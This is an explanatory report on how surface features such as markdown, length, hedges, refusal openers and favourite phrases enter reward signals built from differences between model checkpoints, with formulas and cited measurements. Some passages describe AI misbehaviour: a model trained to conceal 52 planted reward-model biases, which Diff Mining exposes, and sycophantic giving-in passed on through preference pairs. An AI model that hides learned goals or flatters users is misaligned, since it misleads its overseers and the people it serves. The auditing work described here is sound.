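# How Surface Differences Between Model Checkpoints Enter Reward Signals

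## What are checkpoints, reward signals and incidental features?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers turn one into an assistant by training it in several rounds. The later rounds use a reward signal, which is any number or ranking that training pushes the model to raise. The signal can come from a person who chooses between two answers, or from a program that checks a sum. Very often it comes from other language models, through the probabilities two models give the same answer, the answers two models wrote, or the score one model gives another's answer.

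Two language models rarely differ in only one respect. One may write more accurate answers than the other, but also longer ones, with more bold type, more caveats and different phrasing. A reward built from the difference between the models can include all of these differences, even the unwanted ones.

### Training stages and their checkpoints

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model, or untuned model. It continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions.

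Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each stage produces a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A tuned model is any checkpoint from after SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning.

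The Allen Institute for AI has released the data and checkpoints for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Next came a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. The smaller reasoning model, with 7 billion weights, went through SFT on about 2.27 million examples, followed by preference training and then reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

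Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining, so the base model has already seen the kind of text assistants write. Comparing it with the models tuned from it therefore probably understates the difference between an assistant and a model trained only on raw text. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the SFT responses, so Olmo 3 can learn their verbal habits by imitation before any reward is applied.

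The order of stages varies too. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several models from checkpoint to checkpoint, lists OLMo 2 7B as going from SFT to preference training to reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before preference training, followed by a final alignment stage. One branch of Olmo 3 applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. For Qwen3 8B, the study compares only the base and final models. A difference between a base model and a tuned one may therefore come from one stage or from four, and if the intermediate checkpoints are missing, nobody outside the developer can tell which.

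### From preferences to a reward

People can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write an expert answer themselves. The usual way to turn such judgments into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response winning depends on the difference in reward:

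P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Developers estimate the reward function r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. An explicit reward model is a language model with a separate scoring head, trained this way to give each response a single number.

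Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt enter the formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change its predictions. The formula also assumes that a single score can order the responses. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out that no such score exists if raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### From a reward to a policy

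The model in training is the policy, written π(y | x): a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A reward model is reliable only on text resembling what it learned from, and a policy that chases reward alone can leave that territory. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref. This is a fixed checkpoint, normally the one SFT produced:

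maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when policy and reference agree and grows as they part. The best policy has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one, so the optimum π* is proportional to the reference model times exp(r/β). Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*) for each prompt. The policy doesn't affect the first term, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

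Because of the exponential, a small bias in the reward can have a large effect on probabilities when β is small. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for bold type, and two responses differ only in bold type and are equally probable under the reference model. The bold response becomes 1.2 times as probable as the plain one with β = 1, and 7.4 times as probable with β = 0.1.

In this report, β multiplies the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. Some papers use the inverse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) weights the penalty by 1/β, so the optimal policy contains the factor exp(βr) and a large β means strong pressure towards reward.

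Multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Not all developers keep the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from Olmo 3's reinforcement learning to allow freer updates, and report that this neither destabilised training nor led to over-optimisation. Without the penalty, the formula still indicates which responses become more likely, but it does not predict the final policy.

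### Three rewards made from differences between models

**Log-ratios of two checkpoints.** The formula for the optimum can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of two models' probabilities, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward of a response is β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is positive when the tuned checkpoint assigns the response a higher probability than the reference does. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits this quantity to preference pairs and so needs no separate reward model. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared explicit and implicit reward models trained from the same language models, with the same data and loss, so that they differed only in how they computed the reward. The implicit ones relied more on the particular tokens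 in a response, and often ranked responses less accurately than the explicit ones when the responses were paraphrased or translated.

**Preference pairs written by different models.** A developer can create preference pairs without a rater by having a strong model write every chosen response and a weak model write every rejected one. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, wrote the rejected ones. The label records which model wrote each response, and nobody checks that the chosen one is better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reward that best explains such labels is log(p_C(y) / p_R(y)), where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the chosen and rejected writers give the response. This is again a log-ratio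 of two models, although nobody computed one. The researchers found that a habit of giving in to users who dispute a correct answer passed to the trained model through such pairs, although they could find no example of the habit in them.

**Judges.** A judge is a language model that a developer prompts to score or rank responses. In Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a program scores math responses as either 1 or 0, while a judge scores open-ended conversation on a scale from 0 to 1. The default judge was Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode switched off. Qwen3 32B also wrote the chosen responses for preference training, the previous stage, so any stylistic leaning it had could enter the final model at both stages.

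### The substitution test

An incidental feature is a property of a response that can change while the response's content and the values it expresses stay the same. The test is to rewrite the response so that only the feature changes. If the new version makes the same claims and decisions and gives the same advice, the feature is incidental.

*Bold text.* Removing the asterisks around a phrase leaves every claim and every warning in place. Bold type passes.

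Length is an incidental feature only to the extent that it is padding. An opening that restates the user's question can be cut without loss, but cutting one of three exceptions to a tax rule would give wrong advice to any reader it applies to. Data collected from ordinary use seldom separate padding from coverage. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives this as a standard case of entangled features, because complete answers usually need elaboration and so are rarely succinct. The right length also depends on the task, since a summary should be more concise than a story.

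The word "probably" in "The bridge probably opened in 1932" is a hedge. If a model is right about seven times in ten when it writes "probably" and nearly always right when it doesn't, the word reflects real uncertainty, and deleting it changes the claim. If the model writes "probably" in front of everything, including what it never gets wrong, the word carries no information and can be deleted. The sentence looks the same in both cases, so classifying a hedge requires comparing the accuracy of many hedged and unhedged answers from the same model.

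A refusal is not incidental, because replacing it with the help the user asked for changes what the response does and which value it acts on. But "As an AI language model, I cannot help with that" and "I won't help with that" express the same decision, so the stock phrase "As an AI language model" is incidental. If a model uses that phrase mainly when it refuses, it will be hard to tell whether a learned reward penalizes the phrase or the refusal itself.

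### Spurious features in the statistical sense

Research on reward models more often speaks of spurious features, and Lamparth and colleagues give the term a precise meaning. They start from a true reward R, which stands for what the developer really wants from a response, and a list of measurable features φ₁, …, φ_K, such as length, politeness and hedging. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

E[R | x and every φⱼ with j ≠ i] does not depend on φᵢ

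A feature φᵢ is spurious if, once the prompt and the other features are known, learning φᵢ does not change the expected reward. The expectation is taken over a chosen collection of prompts and responses, called the audit distribution, so a feature may be spurious in one collection and relevant in another. On a causal reading, a spurious feature has no direct influence on R and can affect it only through other features on the list. The two readings agree under strong assumptions, including that no unmeasured cause affects both the features and the reward.

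The substitution test is about meaning, whereas the statistical definition is about true value, so a feature can be incidental without being spurious. For example, if putting the key steps in bold makes instructions easier to follow, the bold type has some true value there, though it is still incidental. Conversely, swapping one good illustration for another equally good one changes the content of a response but may not change its true reward. Calling a feature incidental therefore shows that the reward favours presentation, not that it is wrong to do so. The developer can then ask how much presentation should count.

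The statistical definition classes a mixed feature as relevant if it contributes directly to true reward. Length does so through coverage, so Lamparth and colleagues class it as relevant, even when some of it is padding. They describe this as conservative because some exploitation of length will go uncounted. Their definition also requires that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is not always possible in real text, since a three-word reply, for example, has no room for twenty exclamation marks.

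### Why preference data cannot settle the matter

If every accurate response in a dataset is in bold and every inaccurate one is plain, a reward of 1 for accuracy predicts the raters' choices exactly as well as a reward of 1 for bold type, or of ½ for each. These three rewards differ only on responses that are bold and inaccurate, which they score 0, 1 and ½ respectively, and on responses that are plain and accurate, which they score 1, 0 and ½. The dataset contains neither kind, so collecting more pairs of the same sort does not help distinguish the three rewards.

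Real correlations are weaker than that, but they still harm reward models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated responses, and generated preference labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They trained reward models on subsets in which the two qualities were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on new pairs in which the correlation was negative.

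| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation in test | Accuracy, negative correlation in test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem barely shows in the ordinary test scores, but the gap between the two tests doubles from about 5 points to about 10. The correlation across UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal conditions. Both features in this experiment were real qualities, and a reward model with unlimited data could in principle have separated them. The experiment shows only how hard it is to separate them with finite data.

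Differences between raters can also distort a reward model. Medical experts, for example, ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and may like jargon more than other users do. A reward model trained only on the choices, with no information about the raters, can learn to favour jargon for everyone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated a related case with raters who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness. Their reward models received the rater's goal as an input, but when each group rated only its own type of prompt, every model scored below 55% on new pairings of goal and prompt type, where guessing would score 50%.

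Pairs written by two different models closely resemble the imaginary dataset. The label depends only on which model wrote the text, so any consistent difference between the models, whether in accuracy or punctuation, predicts the label.

The recorded choices involve no intervention, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for collecting preference data in which someone varies the features on purpose. An audit applies the same idea to a finished reward signal by changing one feature of a response, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the score changes. This is easy with bold type but often impossible to do cleanly with length, because a response can be shortened without losing content only if some of it was redundant.

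## Which surface features tell a tuned model from an untuned one?

A tuned model usually answers a question in a recognisable style, for example with a polite opening, a bulleted list and a closing reminder. Tuned models also differ from one another, such as when one uses tables where another writes plain paragraphs.

Researchers have measured these differences with three kinds of comparison, and a figure from one kind does not carry over to the others. Some studies compare a base model with its own tuned version, which shows what tuning changed. Others compare two tuned models, which shows how the models that could generate the responses in a preference pair differ. Many compare a model's text with human text, which can show that a habit is unusual but not which stage of training introduced it.

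### Identifying the writer from the text

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier was a text-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, plus a final layer that chooses among the candidate models. Its accuracy would be no better than chance if the candidates all wrote alike.

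The classifier picked the right model 97.1% of the time among five chat models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), where guessing gives 20%. Among four smaller open models from different families, it was right 96.3% of the time for the tuned versions and 87.3% for the base versions, where guessing gives 25%.

Models from one family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% when the task was to distinguish four sizes of the tuned Qwen2.5 model. When only two sizes were compared, it ranged from 63.1% (14 against 32 billion weights) to 85.5% (14 against 72 billion). Common ancestry therefore does not make models indistinguishable, which matters for preference pairs like those for Olmo 3, where a large and a small Qwen3 model wrote the two responses.

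Sun and colleagues also compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, and the classifier was right 96.8% of the time. They normally gave base models the openings of web pages and tuned models chat prompts. If they did so here, differences in subject and genre may account for part of that accuracy.

To find out what the classifier was using, the researchers altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version. A high score means the remaining features are enough to identify the writer.

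| Text the classifier received | Five chat models (guessing: 20%) | Four tuned open models (guessing: 25%) | Four base models (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| No punctuation or markdown | 95.1% | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% | 38.9% |
| Markdown only | 73.1% | 77.7% | 38.5% |
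| Paraphrased | 91.4% | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% | 57.5% | 44.7% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to tell the models apart. A simpler classifier given only the frequencies of words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy on the chat models. The phrases it relied on most often marked transitions or emphasis, such as "certainly" and "overall" for GPT-4o and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also used the common words "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four chat models did.

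For the markdown test, Sun and colleagues replaced all the words with "xxx" and kept only bold and italic type, headers, lists and code blocks. The tuned models were still easy to identify, but the base models were not, probably because base models mostly write plain text. The different prompts may again explain part of the gap.

The results for paraphrases and translations are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues take them as evidence that the models differ in meaning as well as wording. But a paraphrase also tends to keep the order of the points, the amount of detail and the approximate length, some of which are incidental. A one-paragraph summary removes much of this, and accuracy on the tuned open models falls to 57.5%. That is still more than twice the guessing rate, so the models probably also differ in content, specifically in which points they include.

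Asking the models to write differently had little effect on how accurately they could be identified. Accuracy on the tuned open models was 93.0% when the prompt requested a single paragraph of at most 100 words and 91.4% when it requested plain text without formatting. Several features identify a model at once, so removing one leaves others that identify it almost as well. A reward built from the difference between two models has the same redundancy.

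Training on another model's responses also transfers these habits. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, and accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing gives 50%). They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's responses and another on Gemma's. A classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time, although both started from the same base model.

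### Comparing a base model with its tuned version, token by token

A classifier can show that two models differ, but it does not locate the difference within a response. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a way to do this. For each of 1,000 prompts, the tuned model wrote a response, always taking its most probable token. At every position, the researchers gave the base model the prompt and the response so far, and looked up where the tuned model's next token stood in the base model's ranking. They called this position the base rank, η, and sorted tokens into three groups:

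- unshifted (η = 1): the base model also ranks the token first;
- marginal (η = 2 or 3): the base model ranks it second or third;
- shifted (η > 3): the base model would be unlikely to write it.

For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. That leaves just under 8% shifted, although the paper gives a range of 5% to 7% for its three pairs of models. In a response about a dog breed, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size were all unshifted.

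The shifted tokens included openers ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), words that start a list ("Here", "1"), disclaimers and refusals ("However", "sorry", "cannot"), and the first part of "Remember", which introduced a closing reminder. Most of the shift came early in the response. Soon after the fifth token, the base model's average rank for the tuned model's tokens fell below 5, and the probability it gave those tokens kept rising as the response went on.

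These percentages make the two models look more alike than their own responses would. The base model always continues from the tuned model's earlier words, so many unshifted tokens can follow a single shifted opener. For example, once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", a base model can continue it fluently.

Ranks also hide differences in probability. If the tuned model gives a token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.40, both may still rank it first, so the token would count as unshifted. Its log-ratio is log(0.95/0.40), or about 0.87, and an implicit reward would include this difference.

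Lin and colleagues tested how much of the difference between tuned and untuned models a prompt could produce. They gave base models a system prompt and three fixed examples written in the style of an assistant, with no further training. The base models matched or surpassed Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B chat on the researchers' own test. Two of the test's six criteria were clarity and engagement, so a clear, engaging style directly raised the score.

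A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had a base model with 70 billion weights generate text, and whenever its next-token prediction was uncertain, a tuned model with 8 billion weights supplied one word. Most of these words were added near the start. A few stylistic words such as "Sure" were enough to bring the base model's continuations into the narrower range typical of tuned models. Because the tuned model was much smaller than the base model, greater ability is unlikely to explain this effect.

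How much tuning changes the base model's token ranking also depends on the stage of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the base-rank method to models trained on reasoning and mathematics. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of tokens were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted, close to the 2023 figures. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, changed the ranking much less.

Base ranks are of little use for studying length, because whether a response is short or long can depend on a single token, the one that ends it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, instead compared whole responses and found that tuning shifts models towards longer ones, each covering information that the base model spreads over several responses. The extra length that carries this information is not incidental by the substitution test.

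### Diff Mining

Lin and colleagues' method examines only the tokens that the tuned model writes. A habit that appears in rare circumstances will be missing from an ordinary set of responses. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look instead at every token the two models could have written next, on text that need have nothing to do with the training. They compare logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With the default settings, the method works as follows:

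1. Take the first 30 tokens of 1,000 random web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.
2. In each context x, give both models the same text and compute, for every token v in the vocabulary, Δᵛ(x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before fine-tuning.
3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increase in that context.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists. The 100 most frequent tokens are the result.

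Within one context, the difference in log-probability equals Δᵛ(x) minus the same constant for every token. The 100 tokens in step 3 therefore also have the highest log-ratios, so an implicit reward built from the two checkpoints would give them the highest scores at that point.

The starting checkpoint can itself be a tuned model. In the most demanding test, it was Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Other researchers had trained this model to treat 52 invented biases of reward models as real, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then to conceal them. Diff Mining produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "decimal". Changing the reference text exposed other biases. With multilingual text, for example, the method found colour words, which matched a planted bias about responses in Spanish.

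An auditor who didn't already have the list of biases would find this output harder to read. "Chocolate" was among the 100 most boosted tokens in 12.5% of contexts, but so were "for" and "in" in 7% to 8% of contexts. Kocher and colleagues therefore tested whether the token list helps an AI agent work out what a model learned. They trained a small Qwen3 model on false facts about baking cakes, mixed with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every mixture, the agent scored higher with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from an earlier method based on internal activations.

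The method picks up manner as readily as subject matter:

- *Reasoning habits.* For a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay".
- *Persona.* For a model trained to play a lover of mathematics, the Spanish word "matemática" was among the most boosted tokens in 84.6% of contexts.
- *Punctuation.* For a model trained to keep the word "smile" secret, the list included "selfies" and "photographs". Tokens that begin with a dash, such as "—you" and "—it", ranked just as high.

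A variant of the method can separate such influences. It arranges the increases in a table with one row per context and one column per token, then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find groups of tokens that rise together. For a model trained on documents about cakes and code comments, one group held baking terms and another held programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The factorisation largely isolated this purely incidental feature from the content.

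Diff Mining lists single tokens, so it would not show a sentence pattern such as "not X but Y" as a whole. It also keeps only increases, and both models must currently use the same tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does. Most were formatting, punctuation and structural tokens, and few related to harmful content. But the study compared base Llama 3.1 with tuned Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of release rather than from tuning.

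### Refusal wording and the decision to refuse

The word "sorry" is among the tokens that tuning shifts, and a refusal often follows it. Whether a reward penalises the word or the refusal depends on how far the two can be separated inside a model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested this on refusals to questions that a model cannot answer.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small tuned model, answered 235 of 784 factual questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined to answer the other 147. Kazei found a direction in the model's internal state, just before the first token, that separates responses that will be refusals from those that will be wrong answers. Pushing the state along this direction could make every response open like a refusal, most often with a phrase beginning "As". Only about a third of these responses ended as refusals, and the rest went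 on to give an answer.

Kazei then forced the opening words without changing the internal state. Again, about a third became refusals, so the internal push had no more effect than the words did. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the correct answers intact. The direction therefore seems to control how the response opens and to have little to do with what the model knows.

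The wording of a refusal can be separated from the decision to refuse, but the two are not independent. In a substantial minority of cases, a model's opening words change whether it goes on to refuse. A reward that favors or penalizes refusal openers could therefore change how often a model refuses, even if the reward depends only on the wording.

The result varied with the model and the strength of the push. In Gemma 2 2B, a strong push turned 87% of the openings into refusals, and a weaker one turned 30% to 40%. All these models are small, and refusing a harmful request may work differently from declining an unanswerable question. Kazei also found that the direction in Qwen3-1.7B combines refusal openers with apologies, official-sounding language and hedges. A signal that picks up one of these is likely to pick up the others.

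### Favourite words

Most studies of favourite words compare models with people. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) counted words in 100,000 short continuations by a model and in the corresponding human text. Its scores for Spanish match the formula

log((model count + 0.5) / (human count + 0.5))

where the added half avoids division by zero. The adjective "imborrable" (indelible) appeared 68 times in the model's text and never in the human text, for a score of 4.92. A score of zero would mean equal use.

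Tuned models favour some of the same verbs. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), 17 verbs were among the fifty most frequent for all four models tested: GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The subject explains part of the overlap, since one of the verbs is "associate", which has a technical meaning in statistics. Where the overlap comes from the models rather than the subject, comparing two tuned models would miss it, but comparing either with its base model could reveal it.

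Human word choice is changing too. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises evidence that use of "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" rose abruptly in podcasts and academic talks after the release of ChatGPT. A model's habits therefore look more ordinary beside recent human text than they would have in 2020.

### Favourite constructions

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, studied sentence patterns that slow human readers down. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models and counted, among other things:

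- nouns used as verbs ("calendar it");
- lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail");
- three or more nouns in a row ("horror movie soundtrack generator");
- pairs of words that never occur together in a large human reference text.

Clark and colleagues compared the models with human writing of a similar kind. All nine recent models used more of the lifeless subjects and more rare word combinations than people did. The researchers also translated every sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a pattern becomes rarer after the round trip, an ordinary alternative was available. Translation makes almost any unusual prose more ordinary, so a drop for one model is weak evidence by itself, and the differences between models are more informative.

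The Olmo 3 7B models are the most useful for comparing checkpoints. Their overuse of rare word combinations grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model to the reasoning model, and their use of nouns as verbs and of inanimate subjects largely followed the same pattern. The base and instruction-tuned models stayed fairly close to human essays, while the reasoning model resembled the frontier models. But more training does not always strengthen these features. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

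Brevity is the value closest to these patterns. "Calendar it" is shorter than "put it in your calendar", and a reader who knows the subject well may appreciate dense phrasing.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined contrasts in papers on natural language processing. Use of "rather than" rose from 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. The researchers also gave models the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019 and asked for full papers. The original papers used "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.08 for GPT-4o, 1.62 for GPT-5.6-sol and 1.98 for GPT-6-sol. Three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper, but at lower rates than the two newer GPT models.

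Counting a single phrase can mislead. When GPT-6-sol revised the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 per 1,000 words, but the pattern "X, not Y" rose from 1.42 to 1.94, so the two together became slightly more frequent.

Zamaraeva and colleagues also ran three successive checkpoints of the open model Tülu 3 8B, taken after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The rate of "rather than" did not rise across them, and none of the three differed from the human authors on the 2019 abstracts. Tuning doesn't make every model use the phrase more, so whether a reward contains this difference may depend on which pair of checkpoints it was made from. This comparison doesn't settle whether reward training causes such differences where they do occur.

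A contrast is useful when it corrects a mistake the reader might make. Two annotators, who did not know where each passage came from, found about one in ten of the 2026 uses of "rather than" annoying and almost none of the 2019 uses, but they seldom agreed on which ones. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the Mandarin version of "not X but Y", judges each use by whether the context calls for a correction, which can't be determined by counting uses.

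### Persona habits

Some of a model's habits are more like personality traits than word choices. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, Nick and Lily looked for such habits by comparing tuned models' responses to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They ran the responses through a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder to break that model's internal activity into many features with readable labels. Features that appeared more often in one model's responses suggested possible habits, and a language model then checked the responses for them.

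Gemini 2.5 Pro often opened with enthusiastic affirmations such as "Of course!", GPT-OSS-120B used many tables, and Grok-4 tended to point out ambiguities and offer several interpretations. On average, each model showed the habits that the check confirmed 26 to 47 percentage points more often than whichever of nine other models came closest. Similarly, a habit of mentioning goblins spread through OpenAI's models and appeared in unrelated answers.

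Grok-4's habit of stating its assumptions shows why persona is difficult to classify. The statement is padding when a question is clear, but when the question is ambiguous, removing it could leave the user with the wrong answer.

### A catalogue of the features

For length, hedges and closers, the comparisons of base and tuned models give the direction of the difference or a list of typical words, but no rate of use. The best figures for individual phrases come from comparisons of models with human writers.

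| Feature | Measurement | Difference found | What was compared | Real value close to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown and lists | Classifier that sees only formatting | 77.7% correct for tuned models, 38.5% for base models; guessing gives 25% (Sun and colleagues) | Tuned models with each other; base models with each other | Steps that are easy to follow |
| Length | Comparison of whole responses | One tuned response covers information from several base responses (Lake and colleagues) | Base with tuned | Complete coverage |
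| Openers | Classifier that sees one token | About 50% correct for tuned models (Sun and colleagues) | Tuned with tuned | Courtesy |
| Closers | Base rank | "Remember" often shifted (Lin and colleagues) | Base with tuned | A warning the reader needs |
| Hedges and disclaimers | Base rank | "However" and "must point (out)" often shifted (Lin and colleagues) | Base with tuned | Honest uncertainty |
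| Refusal wording | Forced opening words | About a third end as refusals in Qwen3-1.7B (Kazei) | One tuned model, with and without the change | The decision to refuse |
| Favourite words | Log-ratio of counts | "Imborrable" 68 times against 0 (*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*) | Model with human | Precise vocabulary |
| "Rather than" | Uses per 1,000 words | 1.98 for GPT-6-sol, 0.11 for human authors (Zamaraeva and colleagues) | Tuned with human | Correcting a likely mistake |
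| Dense constructions | Change after translation and back | Grows from base to instruction-tuned to reasoning model in Olmo 3 (Clark and colleagues) | Base with tuned | Brevity |
| Persona habits | Sparse autoencoder, then a check by a language model | 26 to 47 points above the closest other model (Nick and Lily) | Tuned with tuned | Warmth; clearing up ambiguity |

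## What does a probability difference between two checkpoints reward?

The log-ratio of two checkpoints is an easy reward to build because it needs no rater and no further training. But it uses only two probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish a change that made answers more honest from one that added bold type.

### From the best policy to a sum over tokens

The best policy under a KL penalty is the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by the constant Z(x). Calling that policy π_tuned, taking natural logarithms and solving for r gives

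r(x, y) = β log(π_tuned(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, and dropping it leaves the implicit reward.

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the implicit reward splits into one term per token:

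r(x, y) = β · Σₜ [log π_tuned(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, earlier tokens)]

Here yₜ is the token at position t.

The derivation goes from a reward to a tuned model, but the algebra also works in reverse. For any two models π₁ and π₂, where π₁ gives some probability to everything π₂ can write, π₂ is the best policy for the reward log(π₂/π₁), with π₁ as the reference model and β = 1. This is because multiplying π₁ by exp(log(π₂/π₁)) gives π₂. The result holds even if π₂'s training used no reward. For example, if a model learned to use markdown by imitating example responses, its log-ratio includes a reward for markdown, even though no rater compared a formatted answer with a plain one.

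### One bold marker against nine words

Suppose β = 1 and a response is about to reach a key phrase. The tuned model gives a probability of 0.40 to the two asterisks that open bold type in markdown, and the base model gives them 0.01. The asterisks add log(0.40/0.01) = log 40, or about 3.7, to the reward.

Later, in advice about whether to pass on a friend's medical news, the response reaches the word "consent". The tuned model gives it a probability of 0.30 and the base model 0.20, so it adds log 1.5, or about 0.405. Nine such words add 3.65, slightly less than the single bold marker. Changing β scales both numbers equally, so the comparison stays the same.

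The marker outweighs the words because the log-ratio measures relative change. Tuning multiplied the marker's probability by 40 and the word's by 1.5, and the formula doesn't account for how much either matters to the reader. A habit that is rare in the base model can therefore have the largest log-ratio. A word that already has a probability of 0.20 in the base model can never add more than log 5, or about 1.6, even if the tuned model always writes it.

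Leaving the marker out also lowers the reward. The combined probability of all other tokens fell from 0.99 to 0.60, a log-ratio of −0.5, so the gap between opening bold type and not opening it is about 4.2. The closing marker probably adds little, because by then both models have the opening marker in context and assign a high probability to closing the phrase with another.

### Style and mathematics in a measured log-ratio

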